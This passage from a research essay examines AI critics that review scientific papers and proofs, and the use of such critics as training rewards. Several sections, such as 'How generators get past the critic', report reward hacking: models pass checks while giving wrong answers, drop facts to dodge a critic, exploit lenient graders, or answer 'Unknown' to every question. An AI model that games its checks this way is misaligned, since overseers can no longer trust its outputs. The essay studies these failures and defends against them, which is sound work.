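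PaperCritic's lead over the best large models is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for its lead is −0.8 to 12.6 points over DeepSeek and 0.3 to 11.8 points over Claude Opus 5. These intervals do not account for random variation between training runs. An eight-billion-parameter version, built on a different Qwen model, scored only 34.9.

Claude Opus 5 also found far more of the known flaws. An author who wants to find as many problems as possible, and has time to dismiss false alarms, would do better with Opus 5. PaperCritic scores higher because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, a choice that may not match what users need.

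Ryu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed or changed:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1 |
| No credit for covering reference flaws | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2 |
| No soundness judge | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6 |
| No substantiveness judge | 52.8% | 35.2% | 36.1 |
| Precision based only on matches with reference flaws | 22.3% | 47.5% | 25.7 |

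The model became too cautious when it received no credit for coverage. It kept its coverage without the soundness judge, but most of its criticisms failed. Removing the substantiveness judge had the smallest effect and slightly raised precision, even though precision requires criticisms to be substantive.

The last row matters most for using flaws as a training signal. Only comparing criticisms with a list of known flaws was much less effective than also checking each criticism's premises. The reward apparently has to be based on an assessment of the criticism itself, which is harder than checking it against a list.

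### "Can you"

Reinforcement learning also changed how the model writes. After the first stage, none of its criticisms contained "can you". After the second, 71.9% did, and 41.9% contained "but it is unclear that".

These phrases probably help because a question asserts less than a statement. One of PaperCritic's criticisms is a request for quantitative evidence that certain altered images share the features of images containing a hidden trigger. The request is sound as long as the paper lacks that evidence, whereas a statement that the images do not share those features could easily be false. Criticisms with "can you" were 15.5 percentage points more likely to be sound than the others.

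Asking for evidence is a normal part of refereeing, and some of these questions are good. But almost every paper lacks some evidence a reader could ask for, so some of the gain in precision may come from safer wording rather than better detection of flaws. Ryu and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

Criticisms of a concrete mistake in notation or equations rose from 0.3% to 9.5% of PaperCritic's total, and they were 25.1 percentage points less likely to be sound than the rest. One criticism marked T(s, a, s′) = T(gs, ga, gs′) as an error and gave the identical formula as the correction. A program that compared the two strings would have rejected it. Such criticisms are the easiest to check, but PaperCritic's reward did not include any mechanical check that could have caught the unsound ones.

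### Nature papers, code, contracts and stories

PaperCritic trained only on ICLR papers, but it also improved at other kinds of reviewing:

| Task | Measure | Untrained | After first stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from Nature-family journals | F1 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code changes | F1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts | F1 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories | Main problem found | 78% | 74% | 90% |

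Training the model to imitate good ICLR criticisms made it worse at reviewing code, contracts and stories, but reinforcement learning then raised its performance above the original level. This suggests that the model learned something more general from reinforcement learning than from imitation, perhaps a habit of comparing claims with the text it is reviewing.

The Nature-family result is the best evidence that PaperCritic learned to do more than match GPT-5.4's judgments. The 50 papers come from a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms of papers in their own fields. The reference flaws were the human referees' criticisms that these scientists had endorsed. PaperCritic covered 49.7% of them, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. However, GPT-5.4 still judged which flaws were covered.

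These results don't establish that PaperCritic also beats the large models on these papers. The best model that Kim and colleagues tested had an F1 of 50.9, but their models could make only five criticisms per paper, while PaperCritic could make eight. Raising the limit from five to 15 increased GPT-5.4's F1 from 41.4 to 58.6, almost exactly PaperCritic's score. The two tests also used different numbers of papers and different input files.

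PaperCritic still performed poorly in absolute terms on the other tasks. Only 8.3% of its comments on code matched an issue a human reviewer had raised, though some of the rest may have been valid. It found 37.3% of the conflicts with the law that had been planted in 100 contracts, up from 15.0%. The story test did not measure false alarms, so a model could score higher just by raising more complaints.

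### Who wrote the answer key?

GPT-5.2 wrote 37.6% of the criticisms in PaperSound-23K but 72.8% of the ones that GPT-5.4 labelled good. That means GPT-5.4 labelled about 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms good, but only about 12% of the human reviewers'.

Some of this gap is probably deserved. GPT-5.2 was instructed to raise specific concerns that matter to a paper's main contributions, while human reviewers also mention minor issues. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues also preferred GPT-5.2's criticisms, rating 60.0% of them correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human referee of each paper and 36.2% for the worst. But those differences are much smaller than a ratio of four to one. Referees for Nature-family journals may be more careful than ICLR's, so the comparison is not exact, but GPT-5.4 may well have favored the work of a closely related model.

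GPT-5.4 may also have the same gaps in knowledge as GPT-5.2. The scientists' most common complaint about AI reviewers was that they lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps such information internal and does not expect authors to publish it. If GPT-5.4 also lacks this knowledge, it will label objections like this one as serious, and PaperCritic will learn to raise them.

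*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can inflate a model's scores when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. This is also a concern for PaperCritic, which is heavily exposed to the problem because GPT-5.2 wrote most of the good criticisms it learned from, and GPT-5.4 labelled them, taught the soundness judge and graded the final test.

Ryu and colleagues addressed this by grading the ICLR test again with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. PaperCritic's F1 hardly changed, at 44.4, while DeepSeek and Claude Opus 5 both dropped to about 33. This is good evidence that PaperCritic's lead does not depend on a grader biased toward it. However, Gemini used the same answer key, so the check cannot detect bias in the key. Opus 5's recall also fell from 73.8% to 54.2% with Gemini as the grader, so whether a criticism is judged to cover a known flaw depends a great deal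 on the grader.

Only one small study had people directly compare PaperCritic's reviews with another model's. Seven researchers each read two anonymous reviews of one paper, one by PaperCritic and one by DeepSeek. Five preferred PaperCritic's review, but five or more would do so 23% of the time if the two were equally good. Each researcher also picked the five best criticisms from the two reviews, and 19 of the 35 picks were PaperCritic's.

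The answer key is also incomplete, as Ryu and colleagues acknowledge. It contains only flaws that an ICLR reviewer or GPT-5.2 noticed, and another reviewer would probably have added more. In the Nature-family study, only about a quarter of one human referee's criticisms also appeared in another referee's review of the same paper. AI reviewers raised some criticisms that no referee had made, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct.

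AI reviewers resemble one another much more than human referees do. Pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. PaperCritic's recall of 51.4% was measured against a list written mostly by GPT-5.2, so it probably overstates the share of all flaws PaperCritic finds. It is also weak evidence of how well PaperCritic finds errors that both people and models tend to miss. Ryu and colleagues could test this by running PaperCritic on SPOT's author-confirmed errors or on papers with planted errors, but they have not reported doing so.

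## Using a flaw-finder to reward the work it examines

PaperCritic rewards the critic. A developer can also reward the generator, the model whose work the critic examines. In the simplest version, the generator receives a reward of 1 if the critic finds no valid flaw and 0 otherwise.

Journals that check papers with statcheck already put authors under mild pressure of this kind, and inconsistent p-values became rarer in those journals. Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over thousands of attempts, so a generator has far more chances to learn which flaws the critic misses.

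### A verifier for proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek used this kind of reward for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The aim was to replace rewards based on final answers, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and many problems require a proof and have no final answer to compare.

Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proposed proof, lists the issues it finds and gives the proof a score:

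- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

To train the verifier, they collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The verifier's reward was

F × (1 − |v − s|),

where v is the verifier's score, s is the mathematicians' score, and F is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

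This formula has a loophole because the reward doesn't depend on whether the listed issues exist. Suppose a proof divides by zero in line 5 and the mathematicians give it a 0. A verifier that also gives it a 0, but for an imaginary mistake in line 2, earns the full reward.

Meta-verification is meant to close the loophole. Mathematicians rated how accurate and well justified the verifier's analyses were, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, M:

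F × (1 − |v − s|) × M.

An imaginary mistake now earns little or nothing, provided the meta-verifier notices it.

The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The verifier apparently got better at giving real reasons for its scores, but not at telling good proofs from bad ones. The evidence for this improvement is weak, because the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier. Ratings by mathematicians would have been much more convincing.

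### Paying the generator to admit mistakes

The generator writes a proof and then assesses it in the same format as the verifier. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because a model that wrote and judged a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. The generator's reward is

F × (0.76p + 0.24h), with h = (1 − |g − p|) × M.

Here p is the verifier's score for the proof, g is the generator's own score for it, and M is now the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. With F and M both equal to 1, the rewards are:

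| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the generator labels it as failed, and 0 if the generator presents it as correct. This is a good feature because a wrong proof does more harm when it is presented as correct.

However, the formula measures honesty as agreement with the verifier. If the generator detects a fatal flaw that the verifier missed, it earns a reward of 0.76 for reporting the flaw and 1 for leaving it out.

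The verifier therefore has to improve as the generator's mistakes become subtler. Shao and colleagues retrained it on the generator's new proofs. To label each proof, they ran the verifier many times and meta-verified every analysis that reported an issue. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof got their score. If no run found a real issue, it got a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

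The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier's assessments. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Because the scores also depend on this extensive search, we can't tell from them how much the reward contributed.

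Competition problems also suit this method unusually well because they fix what the generator has to prove, so the generator can't avoid criticism by claiming less. Researchers choose their own claims, so a model trained to write papers could choose easier ones.

### Predicting success instead of finding errors

A critic can also supply a reward before there is finished work to examine. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) trained critics to judge ideas for improving machine-learning programs. Testing such an idea usually means training a model, which takes a lot of computation. The critic instead reads summaries of the current program and the proposed change, and predicts whether the change will improve the result, worsen it or make no difference.

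This is a forecast of success, not a search for errors. A sound idea may fail to improve anything, and a program that accidentally trains on its test data may get a better score. One proposal was to outline organs in medical scans with a neural network instead of statistical templates. Two versions of the critic disagreed about how well this would work, but neither pointed to a mistake. One predicted a worse result because the network would overfit a small dataset, and the other predicted a big improvement because the network would draw better boundaries.

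Bai and colleagues trained the critics on about 26,500 changes they had already tested. On about 1,500 others, the larger critic was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 58% of the changes in the first part of the training data were improvements, so if the test set was similar, a critic that always predicted an improvement would have scored only about 5 points lower than the larger critic.

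They then used the critics to train another model to propose ideas, with a reward of +1 for an improvement and −1 otherwise. The critic made 16 predictions about each idea. If at least 13 agreed, that prediction determined the reward without an experiment. The researchers ran experiments for the remaining 36.3% of the ideas.

The comparison gave each method 10,000 real experiments. Testing every idea used these up in about 40 training steps, while the critic stretched them to about 110. The table shows average scores on a benchmark covering 11 areas of machine learning:

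| Training | Smaller model (9 billion parameters) | Larger model (35 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 18.67 |
| Every idea tested | 19.57 | 19.29 |
| Critic, with experiments when unsure | 25.21 | 24.55 |

The critic did worse than full testing in four of the 11 areas at each model size. For the smaller model, these were language models, robotics, AI for science, and optimization. For the larger one, they were language models, classical learning, time series, and trustworthy learning. Most deficits were under one point, but the smaller model scored 15.87 in robotics with the critic, compared with 18.83 with full testing.

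The average gain probably comes from the extra training steps, not from better rewards. Testing every idea for 110 steps might have worked better, but it would have taken about 28,000 experiments. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to run the critic 16 times per idea.

This is good evidence that a mediocre critic can reduce how often an expensive test is needed. It is much weaker evidence that such a critic can be used to reward soundness, because Bai and colleagues could run an experiment whenever the critic was unsure, and often no experiment can settle whether a paper's argument is sound.

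### What an imperfect critic rewards

The GPT-5 checker found 60% of planted errors, and about 17% of its flags were false alarms. Suppose a critic with the same rates examines 100 papers, half of which contain one serious error. A paper earns the full reward if it gets no flags. Assume also that no paper gets more than one flag and that all false alarms fall on sound papers.

| | Full reward | No reward |
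|---|---|---|
| 50 sound papers | 44 | 6 |
| 50 flawed papers | 20 | 30 |

Six of the 36 flags (17%) are false alarms, so six sound papers receive no reward. Twenty papers with serious errors are not flagged and receive full reward. They make up almost a third of all fully rewarded papers.

The reward still favors sound papers, which earn 0.88 on average, compared with 0.40 for flawed ones. But the critic's precision falls as the generator improves and errors become rarer. If only 10 of the next 100 papers are flawed, about two-thirds of the flags will be false.

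An average recall of 60% can also hide a type of error that the critic never catches. Suppose it catches 90% of calculation errors but misses every missing control experiment, and a third of all errors are missing controls. Its average recall is 60%, but a paper with a missing control gets the same reward as a sound one, and leaving out the control saves work. Training would remove the calculation errors and could make missing controls more common. This is a realistic worry, since the seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions.

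Running the critic repeatedly helps only if its misses are random. Five independent runs with 60% recall would together miss about 1% of errors, but a critic that never detects missing controls would still miss all of them after five runs.

Requiring a paper to have no flags of any kind would also fail, because the GPT-5 checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers it read, so almost every paper would receive a reward of zero. The reinforcement learning in these studies compares several attempts at the same task, and as Bai and colleagues note, the model learns nothing from the reward when every attempt receives the same one. A usable reward would have to count flaws or weigh their severity, and experts disagree more about severity than about whether a criticism is correct.

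### How generators get past the critic

The evidence on how generators respond to such rewards comes from simpler tasks than writing a research paper. *RLAC* (2025) tried the method on short biographies and code. For biographies, the critic picks one statement that is probably wrong, and a separate program, the validator, checks it against Wikipedia. If the statement is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and if it is right, the rewards are swapped.

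One experiment compared a critic that stayed the same throughout training with one that kept learning alongside the generator:

| Eight-sentence biographies | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Critic that kept learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

The fixed critic led to the most accurate biographies, partly because the generator included fewer facts. Each biography contained about 22, down from 32, even though the instructions still asked for eight sentences. The generator had dropped correct facts as well as wrong ones.

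Many papers would be better if they claimed less. But if the reward is for having no flaws, removing a true claim that the flaw-finder might flag increases it as much as removing a false one.

In the coding experiment, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, but the share of programs that passed an independent benchmark rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 92.1%. With the critic that kept learning, the pass rate rose by 1.8 points, to 93.3%, and the critic's success rate stayed above 39%. Much of the fixed critic's decline was therefore probably due to the generator avoiding its tests rather than to better code. *RLAC* attributes this avoidance to simpler or shorter code.

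Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, created a more extreme case. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the automatic checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. After training, 99.4% of the answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that a model can earn a nearly perfect reward while getting almost every answer wrong. However, the task made cheating very easy, so we can't use these figures to predict what would happen with papers.

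There is also some evidence that generators learn to exploit a grader's tolerance for vagueness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a list of requirements. Three stronger models rechecked the requirements that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

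Both graders mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for things the answer had only implied, and treated remarks on the right topic as the specific claim required. A critic that reads this generously could also accept a vague claim that the evidence doesn't support, though the parallel is imperfect because these graders rewarded answers for including content, not for avoiding flaws.

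There is less evidence that generators would avoid risky questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model rewarded for correct answers ended up answering "Unknown" to every question in one of two deduction tasks. This is only a loose parallel, since the reward didn't come from a flaw-finder.

Rewarding a model for flawless papers gives it an incentive to choose routine questions. If it can write a flawless paper 95% of the time on a routine question and 30% of the time on an ambitious one, its average reward is about three times as high for the routine question. DeepSeek's generator could not choose easier problems because its problems came from contests.

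### Possible remedies

Retraining the critic on the generator's latest work is the best-tested remedy. It helped in *RLAC*, and DeepSeek also retrained its verifier this way. But a retrained critic can learn only about errors that something else has identified, so retraining is not a complete solution. In *RLAC*, the validator identified those errors. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training.

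A critic from outside the training process can also catch errors that earlier critics missed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that proposes possible errors and then checks each one. It was run on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and in every one it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after revision. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. Passing many checks by similar critics is therefore weak evidence that a proof has no errors.

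Mechanical checks are harder to exploit with persuasive wording. *Honesty Is a Race* mentions a project that rewards models for counterexamples verified in Lean, so a model is unlikely to be rewarded for an imaginary flaw. But a mechanical check can be just as easy to exploit if it covers too little, like the checker that read only the last two digits.

Penalizing empty claims would address the problem of shorter and vaguer work, but none of these studies tested such a penalty. A developer could decide in advance which questions a paper must answer and deduct reward for each one it leaves unanswered. The F1 reward used by Ryu and colleagues addresses a similar problem in critics by rewarding both coverage and precision. However, rewarding completeness has its own risk. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with the better grader made answers more complete but less factually correct,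 and judges who did not see the list of requirements preferred the original model's answers.

Human audits can identify wrong answers that the critic accepted, which no amount of data from the same critic can do. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone isn't enough to identify these errors. Every accepted answer gets a reward of 1, whether it is right or wrong, so the record would look the same if all of them were correct.

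In their digit task, they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely. This raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 95.2%, almost as high as the 97.2% they got by checking every accepted answer.

That result is very encouraging, but auditing a paper takes far more work than auditing a few digits and is less reliable. If training produced 28,000 papers, about as many as the ideas in the 110-step run, and the critic accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of the accepted papers would mean checking 3,500. At one working day per paper, that would take one expert about 14 years. Developers would probably have to audit a much smaller share, and Moya and colleagues did not test shares below a quarter.

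A critic can also save experts time without supplying a reward. Nie and colleagues use OSVerify to filter finished solutions before experts read them, and limit the share of valid ones it may reject. With that limit at 5%, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid solutions to research-level mathematics problems, compared with 35.9% when the same model voted on each solution 16 times. If one solution in 100 were valid, experts would have to read about 45 solutions to find each valid one, instead of 68. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection cutoff using the same solutions they tested it on.

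Filtering still favors work whose flaws the critic can't detect. But the generator doesn't learn to produce more of that work unless the developer later trains it on the solutions that pass.

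## Whether a flaw is easier to verify than quality

Using a flaw-finder to reward or filter research makes sense only if checking a flaw is cheaper or more reliable than judging the whole paper. The main cases give some indirect evidence on this:

| Checker | Field and kind of error | Who confirmed the flags | Precision | Recall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statcheck | Psychology, p-values | Researchers, using hand-coded results | 60% to 98%, depending on what counts as an error | 52% | Inconsistencies fell at journals that adopted it |
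| GRIM | Psychology, impossible means | Its inventors, using the original data | All nine articles they could check had a real error | Unknown | Three of the nine needed formal corrections |
| YesNoError | Many fields, any error | Nick Brown | 65% of 40 flagged papers | Unknown | No known corrections |
| Astrophysics audit | Astrophysics, "major errors" | Nobody, though Torrey examined a few | Unknown | Unknown | A public rebuttal |
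| GPT-5 checker | Machine learning, objective mistakes | The study's authors | 83% | 60% of planted errors | No known corrections |
| o3 on SPOT | Several sciences, errors that authors had admitted | The papers' authors | 6%, counting every unlisted flag as false | 21% | Not applicable (a test) |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics and machine learning, planted errors | Language models | Not measured | 71% and 77% | Not applicable (a test) |
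| ChatGPT and other AI, used by Castillo-Ramirez | Mathematics, wrong theorems and proofs | Castillo-Ramirez | Five of five | Unknown | No known corrections |
| Google's model | Cryptography, a gap in a proof | Two outside cryptographers and the authors | A single case | Unknown | The authors removed their main claim |
| Topaz's audit | Biomedicine, fabricated references | Database searches | 91% | Unknown, probably low | Publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the papers |
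| PaperCritic | Machine learning, poorly supported claims | GPT-5.4 | 47% | 51% of listed flaws | Not applicable (a test) |

Checkers tend to do best when each flag is a single definite claim. YesNoError's flags, for example, were right much more often for mathematical errors alone than for errors of every kind. But in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, an automated check rejected most of the mathematical flags on machine-learning papers.

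Low precision may not matter much for training if someone can reject a false alarm in minutes. If checking one flag takes time t and precision is p, finding each confirmed error takes an average of t / p. At ten minutes per flag and 33% precision, that is about half an hour. A critic with 90% precision whose flags each take a specialist a full day to check requires more than a day per confirmed error.

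None of these studies tested whether people are faster, or agree more often, when checking a paper's flaws than when judging its quality. The belief that flaws are easier to verify therefore rests mostly on argument.

### Why flaws should be easier to check

A flag usually concerns one passage, while a paper's quality depends on the whole paper. If a critic flags step 137 of a 200-step proof for dividing by zero, a reader can check the flag by checking that step, but has to check all 200 to confirm the proof. A reader who misjudges one step in 200 on average will judge the flag correctly 99.5% of the time, but has only about a 37% chance of getting through the whole proof without a misjudgment.

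One real flaw can also be enough to refute a claim. If a paper claims that no combination of 20 on/off switches makes a device fail, a single combination that does proves it wrong. Confirming the claim by brute force would mean testing all 1,048,576 combinations.

The person who checks a flag can also be less skilled than whoever found it, because a good flag comes with its evidence. Finding the two graphs that refuted the theorem about neural networks took some ingenuity, but anyone who can follow the arithmetic can confirm the refutation. This matters a great deal if models become better at research than the people supervising them.

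Checking for flaws would also help where peer review is weakest. Referees readily give opinions on a paper's importance, but few have time to rework its derivations or rerun its analysis, so they look closely only at what seems suspicious. On this view, AI should do the technical checking and people should judge impact. This division of labor is sensible for journals, but opinions about importance can be unreliable even when many are available.

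### True, important, or good?

It is easy to confuse whether a flag is true, whether it matters, and whether the paper is good. One paper in the study by Kim and colleagues shows how these questions differ. It presented a method for simulating how molecules move by repeatedly solving an equation built from a set of reference states. The equation becomes unstable if some of those states are too similar. An AI reviewer quoted the line of code that solves the equation, objected that nothing guards against this problem, and reported that the line fails in an extreme case.

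Anyone can run the code to see whether it fails. Whether the failure matters depends on how close the paper's own simulations came to the unstable case, which the paper did not report, according to the AI reviewer. A researcher could rerun the simulations and measure how close they came, which would take longer but still give a definite answer.

Neither test would show whether the method is worth having. A human referee of the same paper was more interested in the method's value, and asked whether it could speed up a more demanding kind of calculation. The referee thought such a speedup would be an important achievement.

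Kim and colleagues also measured how often scientists agree, by having two scientists independently rate 908 of the criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on whether a correct one was significant, marginally significant or not significant.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that truth is much easier to judge than importance, because most of the criticisms were correct and two scientists would often agree on that by chance. If each called a random 89% of criticisms correct, they would agree about 80% of the time. For the three levels of significance, chance agreement would be about 42%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82 and 0.44.

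Expert agreement on which criticisms to reject is especially important for training a critic, and kappa is more informative about it. If both scientists were equally strict, the figures imply that when one called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. A developer who used one scientist's rejections as labels would teach the critic to avoid many criticisms that another scientist would accept.

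The criticisms in this study came from full reviews, so they included broad complaints about methods. The experts who rated criticisms for Ryu and colleagues also agreed only slightly more about premises than about severity. Experts would almost certainly agree much more about whether a column adds up. Narrow flags like that are easy to verify, but much of what referees write is broader.

Rewarding criticisms only for correctness can also favor different reviewers than rewarding them only for significance. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% for the best human referee of each paper. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more significant on average, scoring 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for those referees' correct criticisms.

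### Objections and replies

Some flaws may remain no matter how many flags an expert confirms. This is a serious problem for a reward meant to favor flawless work. One reply is that the reward only has to favor sound papers on average, which even a critic with 60% recall can do.

That reply is correct but incomplete, since checking flags improves only precision. However many false alarms a developer removes, recall stays the same, because nobody checks the flaws that the critic misses. Formal proofs are an exception. Lean can verify a whole proof as mechanically as a single flaw, so a developer can reward correct proofs without a flaw-finder.

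Some of the missed errors may be ones that the literature repeats. In a comment on Castillo-Ramirez's post, Michael Rozynski warned that models learn from flawed papers and so may miss more errors than their users expect. Daniel Tan replied that later training against automated checkers and human verifiers corrects many of these problems. Tan's reply is more convincing for mathematics than for fields without such checkers.

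A critic may also recognize that something is wrong without being able to explain it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries by imitating human-written criticisms. The models' criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had introduced to mislead them. But according to OpenAI's summary, the models were better at telling whether their own answers were flawed than at describing the flaws.

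This gap depended on the task. A forum comment by Jain quotes the paper as reporting it for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. For addition and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the models were better at criticizing wrong answers than at recognizing them.

The 3-SAT result is the most worrying, because flaws in 3-SAT answers are extremely easy to verify. A critic only has to name one condition that the answer breaks. The 2022 models were still better at detecting that an answer was wrong than at naming the broken condition. Current models are far more capable, so the gap may be much smaller now, but *ProReviewer* still omitted some errors it had noted from its reviews. A reward that counts only stated flaws would treat work as sound if the critic left its flaws unstated.

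Severity is another difficulty because assessing it usually requires judgment. A program can sometimes rerun the analysis with the error corrected and measure how much the main result changes. But people can accept that calculation and still disagree about which conclusion matters, as with the black plastic paper.

Many objections to a paper's methods have no agreed answer, as the rebuttal to the astrophysics audit showed. A developer could exclude these by rewarding only flags that come with a definite correction. The reward would be more reliable but would miss some of the worst flaws, such as unfair comparisons. Excluding objections without an agreed answer is probably still the best way to start, as long as nobody assumes that a paper is sound because it passed the check.

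Finally, a correct paper may be worthless. A team could correctly count the commas in a thousand novels and learn nothing of interest. A paper with a false theorem can also be useful, as the widely cited Higgs paper was. Supporters of flaw-finding can reply that soundness need only be part of the reward. A developer could require soundness first, then rank the papers that pass by importance. But that ranking requires a judge of importance, and models have so far done badly at a similar task.

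### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals. One was to measure whether an AI system can get past a monitor more easily if it notices side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. A proposal like this can be free of errors and still not be worth carrying out.

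Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time.

Even Fable 5's score of 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would be a roughly 40% chance that at least one did about as well as Fable 5. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability.

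The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5, scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found two main causes. The order of the two proposals affected the models' answers. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that.

The researchers' 77% applies only to unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Afterwards, agreement across all their judgments was 49%. It was 68% among the judgments they made with strong confidence, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total. The researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion, so more time might have helped.

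The discussions also show why they disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Rereading or a literature search could resolve those. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, which might take an experiment to settle. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no correct way to weigh them.

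More examples of researchers' preferences might not solve the problem either. When Baig and colleagues showed models these examples, the models often used shortcuts, such as going by which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reward based on these preferences could teach a generator to please certain researchers without improving its proposals.

### Why 60% and 83% are not comparable

It is tempting to compare Fable 5's 60% with the GPT-5 checker's 83.2% precision and conclude that models judge flaws better than quality. That may be true, but these numbers cannot show it:

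| | Accuracy on TASTE | Precision of a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two proposals | Report errors in a paper |
| Expected score from guessing | 50% | Depends on how common errors are |
| Can the model skip hard cases? | No | Yes |
| What counts as right | The choice that one researcher made | An error that someone confirmed |

The ability to skip hard cases matters most. A checker can raise its precision by reporting only the errors it is most sure of, but on TASTE a model has to give an answer for all 92 pairs. TASTE also uses proposals for research that nobody has done yet, so judging them is partly a forecast.

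A fairer test would use pairs of finished papers that differ in quality, with an error planted in one paper of each pair. Some specialists would receive one true and one false flag for each pair and decide which flag was true, while others would decide which paper was better. Guessing would give 50% agreement in both groups, so researchers could compare the groups' agreement rates and times directly.

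Some kinds of quality don't depend on anyone's preference. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how well their experiments worked. Each model designed its experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

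So models can show good research judgment when experiments provide the score, even though they predict researchers' preferences badly. *TasteVal* gives the model the problem, so it does not test whether the model can choose a question worth asking. But when the problem is given and experiments can score the results, a developer can reward quality directly, without first searching for flaws. A critic would still be useful for catching invalid results that score well.
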